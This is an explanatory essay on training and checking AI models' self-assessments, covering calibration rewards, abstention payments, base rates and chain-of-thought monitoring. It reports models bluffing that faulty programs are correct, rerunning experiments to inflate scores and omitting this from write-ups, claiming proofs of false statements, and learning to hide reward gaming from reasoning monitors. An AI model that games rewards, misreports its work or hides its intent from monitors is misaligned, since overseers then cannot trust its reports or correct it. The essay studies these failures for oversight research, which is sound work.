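Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages guessing just as the tests do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made a model state its confidence q after each answer and changed the reward to

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Under the usual reward, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.30 on average, whatever confidence the model states. Under the new one, it earns −0.27 if the model claims 90% and 0.09 if it claims 30%.

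Under this scoring rule, a model always does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its honest confidence. If that answer has probability p of being correct, it scores p² on average, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence avoids any penalty but scores 0. A logarithmic penalty doesn't have this property. An honest answer with 30% confidence would score about −0.31 on average, so the deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

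Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions each need facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets. Calibration error is in percentage points.

| Test and training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
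|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 53 |
| HotpotQA, usual reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 37 |
| HotpotQA, new reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 3 |
| Other sets, before training | 53.3% | 0.54 | 40 |
| Other sets, usual reward | 53.9% | 0.50 | 46 |
| Other sets, new reward | 56.2% | 0.68 | 21 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment on maths, the error was 10 points with the new reward and 26 with the usual one. On unfamiliar questions, however, the error was still 21 points, which is large for anyone who wants to set an abstention threshold of 75% or 90%.

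After training with the usual reward, the model's stated confidence on HotpotQA was no better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The probability it gave to the words of each answer did better, with an AUROC of 0.72, so these word probabilities still contained information about correctness that the stated confidence didn't reflect.

### How much to pay for "I don't know"

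A trainer can also reward abstaining instead of penalising mistakes. Adding k to every score in the abstention rule and then dividing by 1 + k gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and k / (1 + k) for abstaining. A reward of 0.6 for "I don't know" therefore sets the confidence threshold for answering at 60%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

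If the payment is too high, a model can learn to stop trying. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, compared the average earnings from an attempt with the payment for a safe reply that no checker can reject, such as "I don't know". If an attempt succeeds with probability p and then earns r, and the safe reply always earns b, the attempt pays better when

pr / b > 1

They tested this in seven settings with small models. The model never ended up abandoning attempts in runs with a ratio above 1. It usually did when the ratio was below 1, although a model could keep making attempts at a ratio slightly below 1 if training improved its success rate quickly enough. On school maths, the model was right about 70% of the time when it answered. A reward for declining that was more than about 70% of the reward for a right answer could therefore teach it to decline most questions, including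 many that it could have solved.

The same comparison explains how training can teach a model to bluff. Suppose a model has to judge whether a program is correct. The program should return the fifth term of the series 1, 3, 5, which is 9, but it returns 7. If the model answers "buggy" and supplies this case, a checker can confirm it. The model is also rewarded for answering "correct", but nothing checks that answer. If the model finds a working counterexample 70% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a counterexample and 0.8 for "correct", then calling the faulty program correct earns 0.8, while trying to find a counterexample earns 0.7 on average.

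Setting the reward for bugs much higher causes the opposite error. At a reward ratio of 3, two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. Bottman and Oblomkov got better results on logic problems by starting training with a generous reward and reducing it later. In three runs, the model stayed at least 67% honest at the reduced reward. When the same model was trained at that reward from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to at most 47%.

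On easier logic problems, a probe built before the model learned to bluff could still recover the right verdict from the model's activations afterward. Someone with only the model's statements could not have recovered it.

### Accepting work because the model says it succeeded

In scalable oversight, a supervisor may accept work they can't fully check partly because the model's self-assessment is positive. Whether this is safe depends on how often the model succeeds as well as how accurate the self-assessment is. Suppose the self-assessment passes 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the supervisor accepts every answer that passes. The table shows the results for 100 answers.

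| Right answers among the 100 | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| 30 | 24 | 21 | 53% |
| 10 | 8 | 27 | 23% |

The self-assessment is equally good in every row, with an AUROC of 0.75, about as good as the household agents' forecasts, but the last row has many more wrong answers that could go undetected. Danek and Wiley's students had the same problem with magic tricks. Most of their answers were wrong, so most of their strong Aha experiences probably accompanied wrong answers.

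When only 10% of a model's answers are right, 80% of the accepted answers can be right only if the self-assessment passes no more than about 2% of the wrong ones. Models succeed least often on hard problems, which often take the longest to check. Supervisors therefore have the most reason to rely on a model's self-assessment for hard problems, where it is least reliable.

The example also assumes, optimistically, that the self-assessment works as well on hard problems as on easy ones. But the probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on school arithmetic was worse at ranking answers to AIME problems. Agents' overconfidence would let even more wrong answers pass a fixed cutoff.

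Retrying can hide how rare success is. An agent that keeps trying until an attempt passes its own check will nearly always have something to submit. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right and the attempts are independent, 77% of what it submits will be wrong. Seeing ten rejected attempts might have made the supervisor suspicious, but the supervisor may see only the attempt that passed.

### Write-ups that overstate results

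The research group Epoch AI found a case of this kind of selection in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjustment for how much its own method slowed training, and Fable 5's method didn't help.

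Both models reported better results than that. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. For example, if a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than the average run. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only briefly in its write-up, and only for some of the measures. Sol didn't mention them at all. Both also described their methods as more original than they were.

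The transcripts show that both models recognised the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The missing information was therefore in the record of the work. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the models' behaviour was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence.

They add that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a reviewer could have checked each sentence, found little to correct, and still come away with the wrong idea of how well the methods worked. The test covers a single research problem and can't show how common this is, but it is a reason for supervisors to ask for the full list of runs rather than a summary of the best one.

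### Admitting failure in mathematics

The strongest models are less likely to claim proofs they don't have. When Dekoninck and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra with false statements, it never claimed a proof in 168 responses. If those responses were independent, its true rate of false claims is unlikely to be above about 1.8%. This limit is close to the rate that the base-rate example requires when only 10% of answers are right.

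This is not yet enough reason to accept the model's proofs. The real uncertainty is probably greater than it appears, because several responses to the same statement are not independent. All the statements were also false, and a false statement may be easier to recognize because attempts to prove it keep failing at the same point. That sign is missing when a statement is true but its proof has a subtle gap.

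Other models were much less reliable at reporting their failures. Gemini 4 Argon averaged about 1.2 points out of 3 per response in October, although admitting failure every time would have earned it 2. At least 40% of its responses must therefore have either claimed to prove a false statement or proved a different statement without saying so. A supervisor who has learned to trust one model's claims of a proof can't assume that another model's claims are as trustworthy.

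### Training models to report failures

Epoch's models left out facts that they had written in their own transcripts, which suggests that training could make such reports more complete. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises some earlier attempts. In self-report fine-tuning, researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models then became more willing to admit to hidden objectives that conflicted with what their developers wanted, even in tests that encouraged them to hide these objectives. Researchers at Anthropic found that training a model to be more honest in ordinary conversations can also improve its reports about itself.

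Training a model to confess might make it worse at its main job. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that researchers can switch on or off. The adapter is off while the model works and on when it reports, so training it can't change how the model does the task.

A trainer can reward a model for admitting failure only if the trainer knows that it failed. This is easy to establish for simple questions with an answer key, but hard for a research project. The evidence that honesty spreads from simple questions to other situations therefore matters, because a trainer could teach it where answers are easy to check. However, a model can report only what it has detected. Such training might have made Fable 5 disclose its reruns, but it couldn't make a model disclose a sign error it hadn't noticed, or mark an answer as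 a lucky guess when it had overlooked the flaw in its reasoning.

### Penalising written reasoning

Supervisors can look for undisclosed failures in the reasoning trace. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, found that GPT-4o could read a stronger model's reasoning and catch it gaming its programming tests. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the same paper showed that when such a monitor is used in training to penalise models for writing about cheating, under enough pressure they learn to hide their intent instead.

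Google reported a smaller version of this in October 2026, when Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* introduced the company's approach to safety and security for its new model. To estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning, Google analysed a small existing training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in a discussion thread, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

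During training, words associated with gaming the reward became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggested gaming became 26% more frequent. The share of these shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned.

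| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

A supervisor who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have seen a small improvement while the model's behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of gaming the reward stayed roughly constant. This suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning kept the model from mentioning the shortcuts, though two small runs can't show how strong the effect would be in a larger model.

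The same could happen to expressions of doubt. If people rate confident answers more highly and a trainer rewards the model accordingly, the model may stop writing "I'm not sure this step works" without becoming any more accurate. Fewer doubts in the trace would then be poor evidence that the work had improved.

### Using self-assessment with other evidence

Even a mediocre self-assessment can save a supervisor a lot of time. In the example where 10 of 100 answers are right, checking every answer takes ten checks for each right one. Checking only the 35 that pass the self-assessment finds eight of the ten, at about four checks each. The supervisor is using the self-assessment to decide what to check first, so a wrong answer that passes wastes one check.

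Combining it with other signals helps more. Suppose a second signal, such as a review by a different model, also passes 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and its errors are independent of the first signal's. The supervisor accepts only answers that pass both.

| Signals the answer must pass | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
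| One | 8 | 27 | 23% |
| Two | 6.4 | 8.1 | 44% |
| Three | 5.1 | 2.4 | 68% |

Even with three signals, about a third of the accepted answers are wrong, and about half of the right ones are rejected. Independent checks are also hard to achieve. The models that graded the 2025 olympiad proofs all missed many of the same kinds of error. A second reviewer that accepts every wrong answer the first accepted catches no further errors. A different kind of check, such as running the code or verifying the proof in Lean, is more likely to catch what the model overlooked.

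The argument against relying on self-assessment is strongest when acceptance affects training. If a model is rewarded whenever a supervisor believes it, training will favour whatever makes its reports convincing. Previously measured pass rates may then no longer apply, as with Bottman and Oblomkov's models, which began to label nearly every faulty program correct. A confident wrong report can also do more damage than an honest "I'm not sure". Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, quoted in Jack Clark's AI newsletter, explain that people who later use a confident wrong number cannot tell that it is wrong.

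A supervisor can protect against this by checking a random sample of the accepted answers and keeping the results out of the model's reward. In the base-rate example, ten checks would find about eight right answers if the model usually succeeds and about two if it rarely does, which is usually enough to tell the two cases apart. But for a long proof or a research project, ten checks could take months. The supervisor may then have to judge the model's reports by how accurate they were on easier problems, where more answers were right and the same reports would therefore have looked more trustworthy.
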